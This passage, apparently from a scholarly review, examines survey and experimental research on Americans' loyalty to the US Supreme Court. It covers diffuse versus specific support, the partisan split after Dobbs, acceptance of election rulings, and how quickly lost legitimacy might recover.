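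Among respondents who most strongly endorsed their scores, Gibson and Nelson's versions of the measure gave drops of 0.17 and 0.34, compared with 0.14 and 0.30 for Bartels and Johnston's. The two teams' measures therefore give similar results among people who consider their scores accurate, which suggests that part of the dispute is about people whom the scores describe badly. But only about an eighth of respondents said their score fitted extremely well, and they may be unusual, because people who readily recognize themselves on a liberal-to-conservative scale may be the ones who judge courts by ideology.

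Americans' ideological disagreement with the Court still explained little of the overall variation in their loyalty to it in 2014. Disagreement and people's answers about accuracy together accounted for only 6% to 11% of that variation.

Bartels and Kramon treat trust, confidence and approval as forms of specific support, meaning satisfaction with an institution's work. If they are right, a researcher who uses trust in the Court to measure loyalty and finds that it depends heavily on approval has mostly compared two measures of satisfaction.

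### Party and loyalty since 2020

Davis and Hitt compiled surveys from 2012 to 2024 that used the six loyalty questions, including two new national surveys from September and December 2024. Republicans and Democrats gave similar answers until July 2016. In September 2020 Democrats scored 0.11 lower than Republicans, equivalent to moving one step toward the disloyal end on two or three of the six questions. The gap widened in 2022, around the time of *Dobbs*, and remained at the end of 2024.

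Gibson's finding that party did not matter may therefore be right for 1987 to 2005 but not for today. Davis and Hitt argue that both parties used to win important cases, and that justices did not reliably vote with the party of the president who nominated them. By 2024 every justice nominated by a Republican had a more conservative voting record than every justice nominated by a Democrat, so Democrats had reason to expect to keep losing.

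Davis and Hitt also thought that earlier researchers had measured specific support too crudely. With a single approval question, researchers cannot distinguish people who dislike recent rulings from people who feel that the Court will never listen to them. Davis and Hitt tested nine questions in April 2024 and recommend three. One is the usual approval question. The other two are whether the Court ignores what ordinary people think and whether it makes the respondent scared for the future of democracy.

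In their survey of 1,000 Americans in late August and early September 2024, this three-question measure correlated with diffuse support at 0.64 overall, 0.74 among Republicans and 0.33 among Democrats. Many Democrats were near the bottom on both measures, and a correlation is usually weaker in a group whose members give similar answers. The lower figure therefore does not show that Democrats kept their loyalty separate from their opinion of the Court's work.

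A correlation of 0.64 means that the two measures share about 41% of their variation. Some of the rest is random error from careless answers. Davis and Hitt's measure has a reliability of 0.82, and if the loyalty questions were still as reliable as in 2014, the standard correction for this error raises the correlation to about 0.75. The measures would then share 56% of their variation, so even under conditions that favor a close link, satisfaction does not explain a large part of people's loyalty.

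The true overlap may be smaller still, because Davis and Hitt's questions resemble the loyalty questions. Davis and Hitt reject this criticism, saying that the two sets are quite different on a plain reading. But one of their three questions is whether the Court ignores ordinary people, and one of the six loyalty questions is whether it should be less independent so that it listens to them more. Someone with a single opinion about whether judges should heed the public could easily give matching answers to both. People who agree with every statement would also score low on both measures.

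Davis and Hitt checked their result by measuring specific support with every combination of two, three or four of their five questions. All but one combination predicted diffuse support after they allowed for party, knowledge, views on abortion and other factors. The exception paired approval of the Court with whether it does what is best for the country, which is arguably the combination closest to Easton's idea of satisfaction with performance. This gives some reason for concern because it suggests that much of the strong link comes from the questions about being ignored, being afraid for democracy and having confidence in the Court.

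It is therefore hard to say how much the relationship has changed since Gibson and Nelson called it small, because the Court became more partisan and Davis and Hitt also changed the measure. Nobody asked their three questions together in 2005 or 2014, so there is no earlier correlation to compare with 0.64. The party gap is firmer evidence of change because it was measured with the same six questions throughout.

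### Cause, and change within a person

Using all five questions on specific support, Davis and Hitt estimated that people with the highest specific support scored 0.62 higher on loyalty than people with the lowest, after allowing for the other factors. Positivity bias could produce the same pattern, because loyal people judge a court's work more kindly. A third factor could also produce both attitudes. Someone who trusts institutions in general might approve of the Court and defend its powers without either opinion affecting the other. We therefore can't infer from this estimate that making a dissatisfied person satisfied would raise that person's loyalty by 0.62.

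Statistical controls help only with the third possibility, and only if the survey measured the right factors. They cannot show which attitude came first. In earlier work, Davis and Hitt estimated that almost three-quarters of the party gap in diffuse support arose because party affected other attitudes, such as approval and cynicism about judges, which then affected loyalty. The calculation assumes that order. If Democrats instead lost their loyalty first and then became cynical about the justices, the same survey answers could produce a similar figure.

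A correlation between approval and loyalty across people also need not mean that a person's loyalty changes when their approval does. Suppose three people rate the Court's work at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and have loyalty scores of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The correlation is perfect. A year later, after a run of unpopular rulings, all three rate its work 0.2 lower, but their loyalty has not changed. A second survey would again find a perfect correlation.

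Conversely, in a country where approval and loyalty are unrelated across people, one shocking ruling could still lower both by the same amount for everyone. The correlation would be zero in surveys taken before and after the ruling, and a researcher who saw only one of them might conclude that dissatisfaction could never reduce support.

Repeating the survey with new respondents shows whether average loyalty has changed, but not which people changed their minds. The gap in loyalty between the parties could widen because Democrats turned against the Court, or because people who were already hostile to it began calling themselves Democrats. Average loyalty among Democrats would fall in both cases, but the Court would have lost supporters only in the first.

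## Surveys before and after court rulings

Researchers seldom know in advance which case will cause an uproar, so their surveys from before an unpopular ruling are often old or cover different people from the surveys taken afterward. But they have surveyed the public about the US Supreme Court often enough to compare several rulings. Until 2022, average loyalty to the Court usually survived unpopular rulings.

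### Rulings that left average loyalty intact

In December 2000 the US Supreme Court's conservative majority stopped a recount of presidential votes in Florida, which made George W. Bush president. In *The Supreme Court and the US Presidential Election of 2000*, Gibson, Caldeira and Spence (2003) used a survey from early 2001 and found little if any loss of legitimacy, even among African Americans. Many people had assumed that the Court damaged its legitimacy by joining such a partisan dispute.

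The result for African Americans is especially useful because most Black voters had backed Bush's opponent, Al Gore. In the country as a whole, new loyalty among Bush's supporters could have hidden a loss among Gore's. Too few African Americans had backed Bush for such gains to hide much of a loss among them. Their steady support suggests that existing loyalty limited the damage from the decision.

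The survey may have missed a drop in support that reversed within weeks. Gore may also have limited the damage to the Court's standing. Davis and Hitt point to his concession speech, in which he strongly disagreed with the ruling but accepted that it was final. Some Democrats may have accepted the ruling because their candidate did, rather than out of loyalty to the Court.

Michael Nelson and Patrick Tucker (2021) had a stronger design, because they followed the same people through President Obama's second term. Nelson described the results in the Niskanen Center's *How the Supreme Court Shapes (and is Shaped by) its Public Support* (2020). Panelists answered the loyalty questions at least a couple of times a year, and their average loyalty barely moved, even after the Court legalized same-sex marriage nationwide in 2015.

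Many individuals did change their answers, and only their ideology predicted how. Nelson's explanation is that the Court gave both sides major victories, so conservatives liked one ruling and disliked the next, liberals did the reverse, and the changes canceled out. The surveys that Davis and Hitt compiled for those years may show a trace of this. Between 2012 and 2016, Democrats and Republicans differed reliably in loyalty only in July 2013 and July 2015, each time within weeks of a major ruling on same-sex marriage. Two isolated gaps could be due to chance, but they are what we would expect if people react to rulings and the reaction then fades.

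### The 2012 health care ruling

Christenson and Glick (2015), in *Chief Justice Roberts's Health Care Decision Disrobed*, surveyed a panel before and after the Supreme Court upheld President Obama's health insurance law in June 2012. People who thought the Court had moved away from their own ideology became less loyal to it, and people who thought it had moved closer became more loyal. The two groups were about the same size, so average loyalty stayed stable.

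The reports that Chief Justice Roberts had changed his vote appeared a couple of days after the decision. Christenson and Glick showed some of their panelists an article about this, which also described lobbying by other conservative justices. Those who read it became somewhat less loyal to the Court. The drop was especially large among readers who thought the Court had moved away from their views. Those who thought it had moved toward their views did not seem to mind how it had reached its decision.

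The article gave disappointed people a reason to think the process was unfair, which is the opposite of what courtroom symbols do in the theory of positivity bias.

This panel also weakens the case for a cushion. Researchers had often treated steady average loyalty as evidence that people tolerate rulings they dislike, but the average can also hold steady because loyalty rises among the winners as much as it falls among the losers. A court in that position needs to give each side some victories, because its average loyalty could fall quickly if the same side started to lose every time. In July 2020 Nelson said that the Court's decisions looked likely to become more one-sided, and that researchers would then be able to observe the effect on its support.

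### The fall in support after *Dobbs*

On May 2, 2022, the news site Politico published a leaked draft opinion in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*. The final ruling, on June 24, overturned *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 decision that had established a constitutional right to abortion. Most Americans wanted abortion to remain legal.

Clark, Paluck and colleagues, in *Effects of a US Supreme Court ruling to restrict abortion rights*, happened to be running a survey shortly before the leak. They surveyed people again after the leak and after the ruling, using both a panel of the same people and fresh samples. The fresh samples guard against panelists changing their answers because they have guessed what the researchers are looking for. The table gives the changes in how legitimate people considered the Court, in percentage points.

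| Group | After the leak | After the ruling | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats, same people | −6.5 | −4.8 | −11.3 |
| Democrats, fresh samples | −7.9 | −3.5 | −11.4 |
| Republicans, same people | +3.2 | +4.6 | +7.8 |
| Republicans, fresh samples | +3.3 | +3.8 | +7.1 |

The leak was unexpected, and no other decision by the Court drew wide public attention between the first two surveys. The first change is therefore unusually good evidence that one event reduced a court's legitimacy. The second change is harder to attribute to abortion alone, because the Court also issued divisive rulings on guns and religion in the same week as *Dobbs*.

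Davis and Hitt ran their own panel from May 2022, just after the leak, to April 2024. Like Clark and colleagues, they found that loyalty fell among Democrats. It dropped by 0.07 on the scale from 0 to 1 between May and June 2022, equivalent to moving one step toward the disloyal end on one or two of the six questions. But they found no gain among Republicans, whose average slipped by a statistically insignificant 0.03. Republicans may have already made some of their gains by the time of Davis and Hitt's first survey, but that cannot explain why Clark and colleagues found a further rise after the ruling itself.

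Gibson compared national surveys from before and after *Dobbs*, using three of the loyalty questions. In three surveys before the ruling, starting in July 2020, about 30% of Americans gave no supportive answer to any of them. In July 2022, just after the ruling, the share was in the low 40s, though more than half the public still gave at least one supportive answer. Gibson, who had spent decades showing that single rulings hardly affect loyalty, now says that *Dobbs* may have done more damage to the Court's legitimacy than any other event on record.

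A third group, led by Matthew Levendusky, had been interviewing about 1,200 eligible voters in each of Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin since the 2020 election. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *‘Politicians in Robes’* summarizes findings from eight rounds of this panel and 18 national surveys going back to 2005. For most of that time, party had only a weak effect on how legitimate people considered the Court. In 2022 Democrats came to see it as less legitimate and Republicans as more so, and the split was still there in 2023. The national surveys show the same split, so it was not limited to the three swing states.

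### How long the loss has lasted

In February 2023, seven months after his first survey following *Dobbs*, Gibson asked the three questions again. The share giving no supportive answer was still in the low 40s, and loyalty had not recovered by a statistically significant amount. Gibson concluded that the damage had persisted for at least six months.

Seven months is too short to show that lost support does not return. Suppose the share giving no supportive answer had risen by 12 points, and a tenth of the remaining increase had then disappeared each quarter, as in the earlier worked example. By February 2023 the share would have fallen by less than 3 points, a change that two ordinary national surveys could easily miss. Gibson's result rules out a rapid recovery but is compatible with the loss having a half-life of twenty months.

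The next survey, in October 2023, is harder to reconcile with that rate. About 5 of the 12 points should have come back by then, but Gibson found that loyalty appeared to have reached a new low, considerably below his other readings since *Dobbs*. This time he asked all six standard questions, and 46% of people gave no supportive answer to any of them. He had used only three of the questions before, so that percentage is not directly comparable with the earlier ones. But anyone who gave no supportive answer to the six also gave none to those three, so the share on the three must have been at least 46%.

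A different firm conducted the October survey, so some of the apparent decline may come from how it recruited people. Davis and Hitt's panel avoids this problem and also shows a decline. Between three-quarters and four-fifths of the panelists in each party were less loyal in April 2024 than in May 2022, though most of the declines were modest. If people had only been answering a little carelessly, about as many should have become more loyal as less loyal. Oddly, most Republican panelists became less loyal even though the court kept ruling their way, and Davis and Hitt have no explanation for this.

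Democrats' average loyalty recovered slightly after June 2022, then stayed low through two more national surveys in late 2024. If loyalty had recovered by a tenth of the remaining loss each quarter, about two-thirds of the loss would have been restored by then, two and a half years after the ruling. Republicans' average loyalty had settled near its early-2010s level.

More recent evidence mostly concerns approval rather than loyalty. The American Bar Foundation noted in 2026 that opinions of the Court had tended to rebound in the years after an unpopular decision, but that the share of Democrats with a favorable view had remained low since *Dobbs*. In *Partisan sorting, fatalism, and Supreme Court legitimacy*, Davis and Hitt (2025) describe Democrats' attitude toward the Court as fatalistic and expect it to last, especially if the justices uphold constitutionally doubtful actions by the Trump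 administration.

These readings would be evidence against recovery at that rate if the Court had stopped angering Democrats after *Dobbs*, but it did not. In June 2023 it ended race-conscious college admissions and struck down President Biden's plan to forgive student loans, and in July 2024 it gave former presidents broad immunity from prosecution. Support may have been recovering while new rulings reduced it, or *Dobbs* may have lowered the level to which support returns, leaving little to recover. Either would keep support low and flat. Researchers could tell the two apart only if the Court went a few years without angering Democrats.

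### Whether democratic values restored any support

Gibson could also use the February 2023 survey to look for the values-based regeneration that Mondak and Smithey had proposed. If it was happening, people's loyalty to the Court should have depended less on their opinion of *Dobbs* than it had in July 2022, and heavily on their democratic values.

The evidence supported the first part. In July 2022, opinions of the ruling predicted loyalty to the Court much more strongly among people who had heard a great deal about the ruling than among people who had heard little. The coefficient for this difference fell from 0.43 to 0.15 by February 2023. The moral intensity of people's views on abortion also predicted their loyalty in 2022, but no longer did in 2023. Once Gibson controlled for general satisfaction with the Court, the remaining direct effect of the ruling was so weak that its statistical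 significance depended on which other variables he included.

Democratic values strongly predicted loyalty. Gibson measured open-mindedness, support for the rule of law and a preference for individual liberty. Adding them to his model raised the share of the variation in loyalty it explained from 26% to 44%. In a July 2020 survey, adding three similar values had raised the share by only 10 points. The questions differed between the surveys, so a precise comparison is unwise, but the link was at least as strong as before the ruling.

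Gibson calls this suggestive, but the evidence is weak even for a suggestion. Nobody measured democratic values just after *Dobbs*, so their link with loyalty may never have weakened. Each survey also sampled different people, so the surveys cannot show whether those with strong democratic values regained more loyalty than everyone else.

A more basic problem is that the link between democratic values and loyalty can be strong even when support is low. If *Dobbs* had lowered everyone's loyalty by the same amount, people with strong democratic values would still be the most loyal, and the link would be as strong as before even though nobody had recovered. The October 2023 survey comes close to this, with the link about the same as in 2020 but loyalty much lower.

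That survey also contains evidence against regeneration. Sixteen months after the ruling, satisfaction with the Court's decisions predicted loyalty much better than it had in 2020, largely because dissatisfied people had withdrawn their support. During regeneration, Gibson expects values to regain influence and loyalty to depend less on whether people like the Court's recent decisions. The Annenberg Public Policy Center likewise reports that knowledge of the Court and support for key democratic values no longer protect it as they once did. Regeneration could still be under way, since nobody knows how long it should take, but these surveys do not show it.

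### Why *Dobbs* was different

*Dobbs* received far more attention than most rulings. It overturned *Roe v. Wade*, which is usually the case Americans name if they can name any Supreme Court case. Levendusky's group found that the *New York Times* published more stories about the Court in 2022 than in any year since 2008, and that 60% of the coverage concerned *Dobbs* and abortion. People cannot turn against a court over a ruling they have never heard of, and Gibson's results for 2022 confirm that awareness mattered.

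But attention cannot be the whole explanation, because *Bush v. Gore* decided a presidential election and hardly anyone could have missed it. Many people see abortion, unlike a recount, as a moral question, and Gibson thinks this made the reaction to *Dobbs* stronger. Moral feeling explains the size of the initial drop better than its persistence, though, because by February 2023 the moral content of people's views no longer predicted their loyalty to the Court, yet support for the Court had not recovered.

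The two rulings also came from very different courts. In 2000 justices still crossed party lines in major cases, and Democrats could expect to win some of them. By 2022 Democrats had watched Senate Republicans refuse a hearing to Merrick Garland, President Obama's nominee, and then confirm three of President Trump's nominees. More than 20 million Americans saw Christine Blasey Ford testify that one of the three, Brett Kavanaugh, had sexually assaulted her in high school, which he denied. Another, Amy Coney Barrett, replaced the liberal justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg shortly before the 2020 election, although Republicans had argued in Garland's case that the Senate should not fill a seat in a presidential election year.

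Davis and Hitt think these accumulated one-sided disappointments matter more than the abortion ruling alone. Democrats' loyalty did start to fall before the ruling. It was already below Republicans' in September 2020, and by May 2022 it had fallen another 0.13, almost twice as much as it fell between May and June. Some of that 0.13 must be due to the leak, which came just before the May survey. Glick (2023), in *Is the Supreme Court's Legitimacy Vulnerable to Intense Appointment Politics?*, also found that Democrats' views changed around the time of Ginsburg's death.

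Levendusky sees no real evidence of a party split before 2022. Gibson's three surveys before *Dobbs* found steady overall loyalty, but this could also have happened if Republicans were gaining loyalty while Democrats were losing it. Gibson also found that party did not predict loyalty in 2022 or 2023 once he controlled for other attitudes, such as people's opinion of *Dobbs*. Davis and Hitt would reply that party affects loyalty through those attitudes, so controlling for them hides most of its effect.

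The sudden fall after the leak is difficult to explain by slowly accumulating disappointment. More than half of the 11-point decline among Democrats in Clark and colleagues' study came within weeks, over one document. Accumulation could still explain this if earlier disappointments had left many Democrats close to giving up on the Court. Gibson allows for this, writing that a blockbuster event can push dissatisfied people "over the cliff". It also fits panel evidence from Boston and Krewson, who found that major decisions and vacancies change people's approval of the Court, and that changes in approval then change how legitimate they consider it.

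The leak may also have shown some people that the Court was more conservative than they had thought. In *A decade-long longitudinal survey shows that the Supreme Court is now much more conservative*, Jessee, Malhotra and Sen (2022) compared Americans' views on the issues before the Court with the Court's own positions. The Court had become much more conservative than the public since 2020, but many people still underestimated how conservative it was. A liberal who learned this from *Dobbs* would have had a reason to revise her opinion of the Court permanently, lowering her baseline in the refill equation, because her old belief about the justices would not return when her anger at the ruling faded.

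One-sided rulings best explain all the cases. Average loyalty held while the Court was giving victories to both parties and fell after it stopped, as Nelson had suggested it might. But *Dobbs* was also the most prominent and most morally charged of these rulings, and it followed the most bitterly contested appointments. To separate these causes, researchers would need an equally controversial ruling from a court that still gave victories to both parties, or a long run of low-profile rulings that all favored one party.

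### Support for changing the Court

If people have stopped caring about the Court's independence, they should be more willing to change how it works. The two best-known proposals are term limits for justices and adding justices. Clark and colleagues found that support for both rose among Democrats after the leak. In the panel, it rose relative to Republicans' support by 7.8 points for term limits and 4.9 points for adding justices. After the ruling, support for term limits rose by about the same amount again. Support for adding justices also rose further in the panel, but not in the fresh samples.

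Davis and Hitt collected polls from the past decade on term limits for justices and on adding justices. Term limits had more supporters than opponents in both parties. Support was high throughout among Democrats and had fallen slightly among Republicans since 2016. Low loyalty to the Court therefore did not make term limits popular, and many people who favor them may be loyal to it. Support for adding justices is a better sign of hostility. It averaged over 60% among Democrats, but Republicans strongly opposed the idea.

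In a 2025 survey, Davis and Hitt asked about 18-year terms and about expanding the Court from nine justices to thirteen over twelve years. People with more diffuse support were more likely to oppose both changes. This is partly true by definition, since the survey measures diffuse support by asking whether people would remove justices or make the Court less independent. A more informative finding is that Democrats who were satisfied with the Court's work were also more opposed to both changes, while Republicans' satisfaction made no difference.

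Neither change has happened. Members of Congress have introduced bills for term limits, but when Davis and Hitt published their book in April 2026, Democrats did not have the votes to pass them. Davis and Hitt think the Court probably has enough public support left to protect it. That may be right, but the shortage of votes in Congress would have had the same result even if the Court had no support left.

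The people most willing to change the Court also put little pressure on politicians to do it. Davis and Hitt (2024), in *Diffuse Support, Partisanship, and the Electoral Relevance of the Supreme Court*, asked 1,384 Americans in the week before the 2022 midterm elections to rank seven issues by their importance to their vote. Less than five months after *Dobbs*, most did not rank the Court as a top priority, and people with low diffuse support for the Court ranked it lower than people with high support did. In an experiment in the same study, Democrats rated a candidate who favored reform only modestly higher than one who took no position.

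## Experiments on accepting unwelcome decisions

Experiments can isolate a ruling's effect because researchers randomly assign which ruling each participant hears about. Surveys taken before and after a real ruling mix its effect with those of news coverage, party leaders' reactions and memories of earlier rulings.

Researchers have used experiments to test whether legitimacy makes people accept decisions they oppose, and whether an unwelcome decision reduces legitimacy. The first question is harder to test because researchers can't randomly assign people a lifelong loyalty to a court. Instead, they vary something related to legitimacy, such as which institution made the decision or whether people see a judge's robe.

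### Whether legitimacy brings acceptance

Gibson, Caldeira and Spence (2005), in *Why do people accept public policies they oppose?*, ran an experiment within a representative national survey of Americans. They tested whether people's willingness to accept an objectionable policy depended on the legitimacy of the institution behind it, on party, on respect for the rule of law, or on what they stood to gain. Legitimacy increased acceptance, and it did so more effectively for the Supreme Court than for Congress. Party had little influence, which fits surveys from the same period in which Republicans and Democrats were about equally loyal to the Court.

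This supports the idea of a cushion, but the Court's advantage over Congress may come from different public expectations rather than more stored loyalty. People expect legislators to do what voters want and judges to follow the law. An unpopular ruling can therefore seem like a normal part of the Court's job, even to people who would see an unpopular law as a failure by Congress.

Fontana and Braman (2012) also compared the Supreme Court with Congress. They told half of their participants about a decision protecting a constitutional right to gay marriage, and the other half about one protecting a right to carry a concealed weapon. Within each half, some people read that the Court had made the decision and others that Congress had. The results suggested that people prefer whichever institution they expect to support their own worldview. If so, some apparent loyalty to a court may be an expectation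 that it will rule the way people want.

People's views on the issue itself also became more extreme in reaction to a Supreme Court decision. They may still have accepted the Court's authority, since an opponent of gay marriage can dislike it more than ever and still regard the ruling as binding. But the reaction suggests that a ruling alone does not calm a dispute. Nor do rulings often change people's minds. Citrin and Egan, in *When the Supreme Court Decides*, told people about real rulings in 2006, and opinion moved slightly toward the Court's position on only one of three issues.

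Positivity bias, the theory that a court's symbols help people tolerate its rulings, has better experimental evidence. In *Legitimacy, Losing, But Accepting*, Gibson, Lodge and Woodson (2014) randomly varied whether people saw symbols such as a robe, a gavel and the Court's temple-like building. Normally, the more a ruling disappoints people, the more willing they are to challenge it, but this link disappeared among people who saw the symbols. Because assignment was random, existing loyalty cannot explain the difference, though the effect may not outlast the survey.

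### Who should accept a ruling on the 2020 election

In the fall of 2020, it seemed possible that the Supreme Court would decide the presidential election. President Trump had said he wanted nine justices in place because he expected a dispute over mail ballots to reach the Court. Bartels and Kramon (2025), in *Can the Supreme Court Generate Public Acceptance of Election Rulings?*, ran four surveys that fall, each with a new sample of about 1,000 people.

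In the first three surveys, the researchers asked whether a candidate should accept a Supreme Court ruling on the election outcome "even if he loses", naming either Trump or Joe Biden at random. More than 90% of people in each party consistently said that the other party's candidate should accept such a ruling, but fewer said the same of their own candidate.

| When the survey took place | Democrats who said Biden should accept a loss | Republicans who said Trump should accept a loss |
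|---|---|---|
| October 9–19, after Trump nominated Amy Coney Barrett | 69% | 76% |
| October 27–November 2, after the Senate confirmed her | 62% | 86% |
| November 9–14, after news networks declared Biden the winner | 48% | Slightly below 86% |
| December 18–29, after the Court dismissed a challenge to Biden's victory | 73% | 76% |

In the November survey, Democrats were 48 percentage points less likely to say Biden should accept a loss than to say Trump should. The equivalent gap among Republicans was about 8 points. Bartels and Kramon conclude that the Court could not have won broad acceptance when it most needed to, and that any ruling for Trump could have caused a legitimacy crisis.

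Low acceptance in November does not necessarily mean that Democrats had rejected the Court's authority. Biden had won, and Trump's claims of fraud lacked good evidence. As Bartels and Kramon acknowledge, a Democrat who said Biden should not accept defeat may have been defending the election against a court she feared would overturn it. She might still have accepted an unwelcome ruling on almost anything else.

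The 25-point rise in December is also poor evidence that a reservoir can refill within six weeks. The Court had just refused to hear Texas's attempt to invalidate the electoral votes of four states that Trump had lost, and the Electoral College had elected Biden, so Democrats risked nothing by saying that Biden should accept the Court's decisions. The question had also changed, from one about a possible future ruling to one about all the Court's decisions on the election.

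Gibson's research, which Bartels and Kramon cite, found, however, that the Court's legitimacy remained intact through the election period. If loyalty held steady while Democrats' acceptance fell by 21 points, then loyalty is not always enough to cushion a court against unpopular decisions. Acceptance also depends on what the court decides and what people think its judges' motives are. A government with high support in a poll therefore could not assume that the public would tolerate a particular emergency measure.

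Average acceptance can also hide a dangerous minority. In December, about 34% of strong Republicans said that Trump should not accept the Court's decisions, although he had appointed three of the nine justices. On January 6, 2021, a crowd of his supporters attacked the Capitol, which mattered more than anyone's survey answers. Surveys like these ask what somebody ought to do, and respondents face no consequences for their answers. Those who reject a ruling may only be expressing anger, and others who say they would accept it may later join a protest.

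### Rule-of-law beliefs and party advantage

In 2022 Davis and Hitt ran an experiment with 4,075 Americans that casts doubt on the idea that people who believe in the rule of law are readier to respect rulings that hurt their own side. Each person read a short news item about a Supreme Court case on closing polling places in Pennsylvania's cities. The versions differed in whether the Court allowed or blocked the closures, and in whether the closures would make voting harder for Democrats or for Republicans.

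People then rated their agreement with the ruling from 1 to 5. On average, they agreed 0.71 points more with rulings that kept polling places open. But when the Court allowed closures, agreement was 0.75 points lower among people whose party stood to lose than among people whose party stood to gain. Those who stood to gain were close to the midpoint of the scale, so most were not enthusiastic about making voting harder for their opponents but did not object much. When the Court blocked the closures, the gap between winners and losers was only 0.27 points.

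Davis and Hitt had asked participants beforehand how committed they were to the rule of law in general. The partisan gap over polling-place closures was very large among the most committed, who were untroubled by a ruling that made voting harder as long as their own party benefited. When the Court kept polling places open, people more committed to the rule of law agreed more with the ruling, but only if their own party gained. Davis and Hitt conclude that belief in the rule of law can serve as a pretext for accepting rulings that damage democracy.

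The experiment is weaker evidence about acceptance than about approval, because people rated their agreement with the ruling. Someone who rated it 1 might still have thought election officials had to follow it. Davis and Hitt also could not randomly assign belief in the rule of law, so some related trait may explain why people committed to it reacted as they did.

The result casts some doubt on values-based regeneration, the hypothesis that democratic values restore support for a court. If those values mainly make people more pleased when their own side wins, they will not restore support among people whose side lost. Mondak and Smithey could reply that they expected support to recover only after anger had faded, which an experiment that measures first reactions cannot test.

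In survey experiments with the general public, *Legitimacy from Decision-Making Influence and Outcome Favourability* found that people considered a decision much more acceptable when it went their way. The losing side can also be a whole country rather than a party. The European Union, for example, can punish member states that weaken the rule of law. In *Enforcement and Public Opinion*, Toshkov, Mazepus and colleagues designed an experiment on whether people see such sanctions as legitimate when their own country suffers, considering national identity and fair procedure as well as party.

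Results for the US Supreme Court may not apply to courts elsewhere, because the Court is unusually old. A younger court may not have had enough time to build the loyalty that would help people accept rulings they dislike.

### Whether one ruling reduces loyalty

In 1992 Jeffery Mondak proposed that the Supreme Court can make an unpopular policy more acceptable by endorsing it, but damages its own standing by doing so. This "political capital" hypothesis closely resembles Jesse Choper's argument for judicial restraint. Mondak tested it on a single class of undergraduates. Fontana and Krewson (2022), in *The Costs of Policy Legitimation*, repeated the test in February 2020 with 566 Americans from a nationally representative sample. About half read that the Court had just upheld affirmative action, allowing universities to consider race in admissions. The others read nothing about a ruling.

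The ruling increased support for affirmative action among Democrats, who were already inclined to favor it. It did not change Republicans' views of the policy, but it lowered their opinion of the Court. They became more likely to say that politics drove its decisions and that it did not understand their communities' problems, and they gave its appointments more weight in their presidential vote. Democrats' opinion of the Court did not improve. This suggests that the Court lost some legitimacy without making Republicans more willing to accept the policy.

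But Fontana and Krewson also asked whether the Court should have less right to decide some controversial issues, which is one of the six standard questions on diffuse support. The ruling had no statistically significant effect on the answers. It may have damaged the Court's image without making people more willing to limit its powers. With fewer than 300 people in each group, though, the experiment could easily have missed a small change.

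Gibson tested the difference between the two kinds of support more directly in the October 2023 survey in which loyalty reached a new low. The survey first measured diffuse support with all six questions, along with satisfaction with the Court's policies, ratings of its job performance, and how far people thought the Court was from their own ideology. It also covered their views on abortion.

Gibson then asked people to imagine that the Supreme Court had issued a new ruling. For some, the ruling legalized abortion in nearly all circumstances throughout the country, and for others it outlawed abortion in nearly all circumstances. The ruling outlawing abortion goes well beyond *Dobbs*, which left the matter to the states. Gibson assigned the rulings at random but took people's views into account, so that about a third heard a ruling they were likely to welcome and two-thirds heard one they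 were likely to oppose. Finally, the survey repeated the questions about the Court.

Diffuse support barely changed after the ruling. On a scale from 0 to 1, average support rose by 0.01 among people who heard a welcome ruling and did not change (0.00) among people who heard an unwelcome one, a difference that was not statistically significant. Of the 1,194 people in the analysis, 58% gave as many loyal answers after the ruling as before it, and the scores from before and after had a correlation of 0.88.

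Specific support did change, with statistically significant differences of 0.17 units between the groups in both policy satisfaction and job ratings. The difference in policy satisfaction came mainly from a small rise among the winners, while the difference in job ratings came mainly from a small fall among the losers. Gibson therefore saw no clear sign that people react more strongly to either good or bad news, whereas Fontana and Krewson had found harm among opponents and no gain among supporters.

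The ruling did not change people's perceived ideological distance from the Court either. This counts against Bartels and Johnston's version of the running tally, which depends on people revising that distance after a ruling. A ban on nearly all abortions ought to make a court look more conservative, but after *Dobbs* many people may have already thought the Court so conservative that such a ban would not have surprised them.

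Diffuse support did not change, though the sample was large enough that an average fall of 0.02 would very probably have shown up. About 800 people heard an unwelcome ruling, and individual changes had a standard deviation of 0.12. Democrats' loyalty had fallen by 0.07 on the same scale between May and June 2022, around the time of *Dobbs*.

People may have repeated their earlier answers to seem consistent, since only minutes had passed, and this could hide some loss of loyalty. A wish to seem consistent cannot be the whole explanation, because the same people changed their answers about the Court's performance. That change is slightly odd, since the ruling was imaginary and the Court had not done anything. Some may have treated the ruling as news, or used the second set of questions to express how it made them feel.

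Diffuse support does shift in some experiments. *Supreme Court Legitimacy in a New Media Era* (2026) reports an experiment in which people read an article about an election law ruling, with the ruling's ideological direction and the style of coverage varied. The ruling and descriptions of the Court in ideological terms both affected the Court's legitimacy in ways that depended on the reader's party, while a negative tone had no effect. Legitimacy may have shifted here because an article makes more of an impression than a one-sentence hypothetical, and because a ruling on election law can affect which party holds power.

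### Why *Dobbs* did more damage

Gibson suggests that a ruling can change people's loyalty only during a short "open window". By October 2023 Americans had spent more than a year thinking about the Court and abortion. Those who were going to turn against the Court over abortion had probably done so, and they learned little from an imaginary second ruling. This is plausible, but it can't explain why willingness to limit the Court's powers did not change significantly in Fontana and Krewson's experiment, which concerned a different issue and took place two years before *Dobbs*.

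People also hear about a real ruling for much longer than a survey lasts. After *Dobbs*, journalists, politicians and friends talked about the Court for months, and many people saw abortion become illegal in their own state. Someone who reads one sentence about an imaginary ruling has no time to discuss it or to hear from people she trusts that the justices have betrayed the country. The experiment isolates the effect of learning about a decision, but much of the damage a real decision does to the Court's legitimacy may come from what other people say about it.

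The experiment fits Gibson's prediction that specific support changes first. But because the interview ended minutes after the ruling, it does not test whether accumulated dissatisfaction later wears down loyalty, and the results would have been the same if lower satisfaction never reduced loyalty.

These experiments also did not expose anyone to repeated losses, which Easton, like Davis and Hitt, considers necessary for serious erosion of support. Small falls in support could accumulate into a large one. Gibson's experiment could have missed an average fall of 0.01, and seven of those would equal the entire fall among Democrats between May and June 2022, provided that little support returned between rulings.

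Researchers could test this by sending the same people news of real rulings over a year or more. Some would hear mostly about their own side's defeats, and others about a mix of victories and defeats. The researchers would measure everyone's loyalty again several months after the last message.

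## Long-run polls of courts and governments: how fast support returns

Pollsters have asked Americans about the federal government since 1958 and about the courts since 1972, long enough to show whether lost support comes back. But these polls mostly measure trust or approval. If diffuse support changes more slowly, as Gibson expects, it may recover well after trust and approval do.

### Estimating a refill rate

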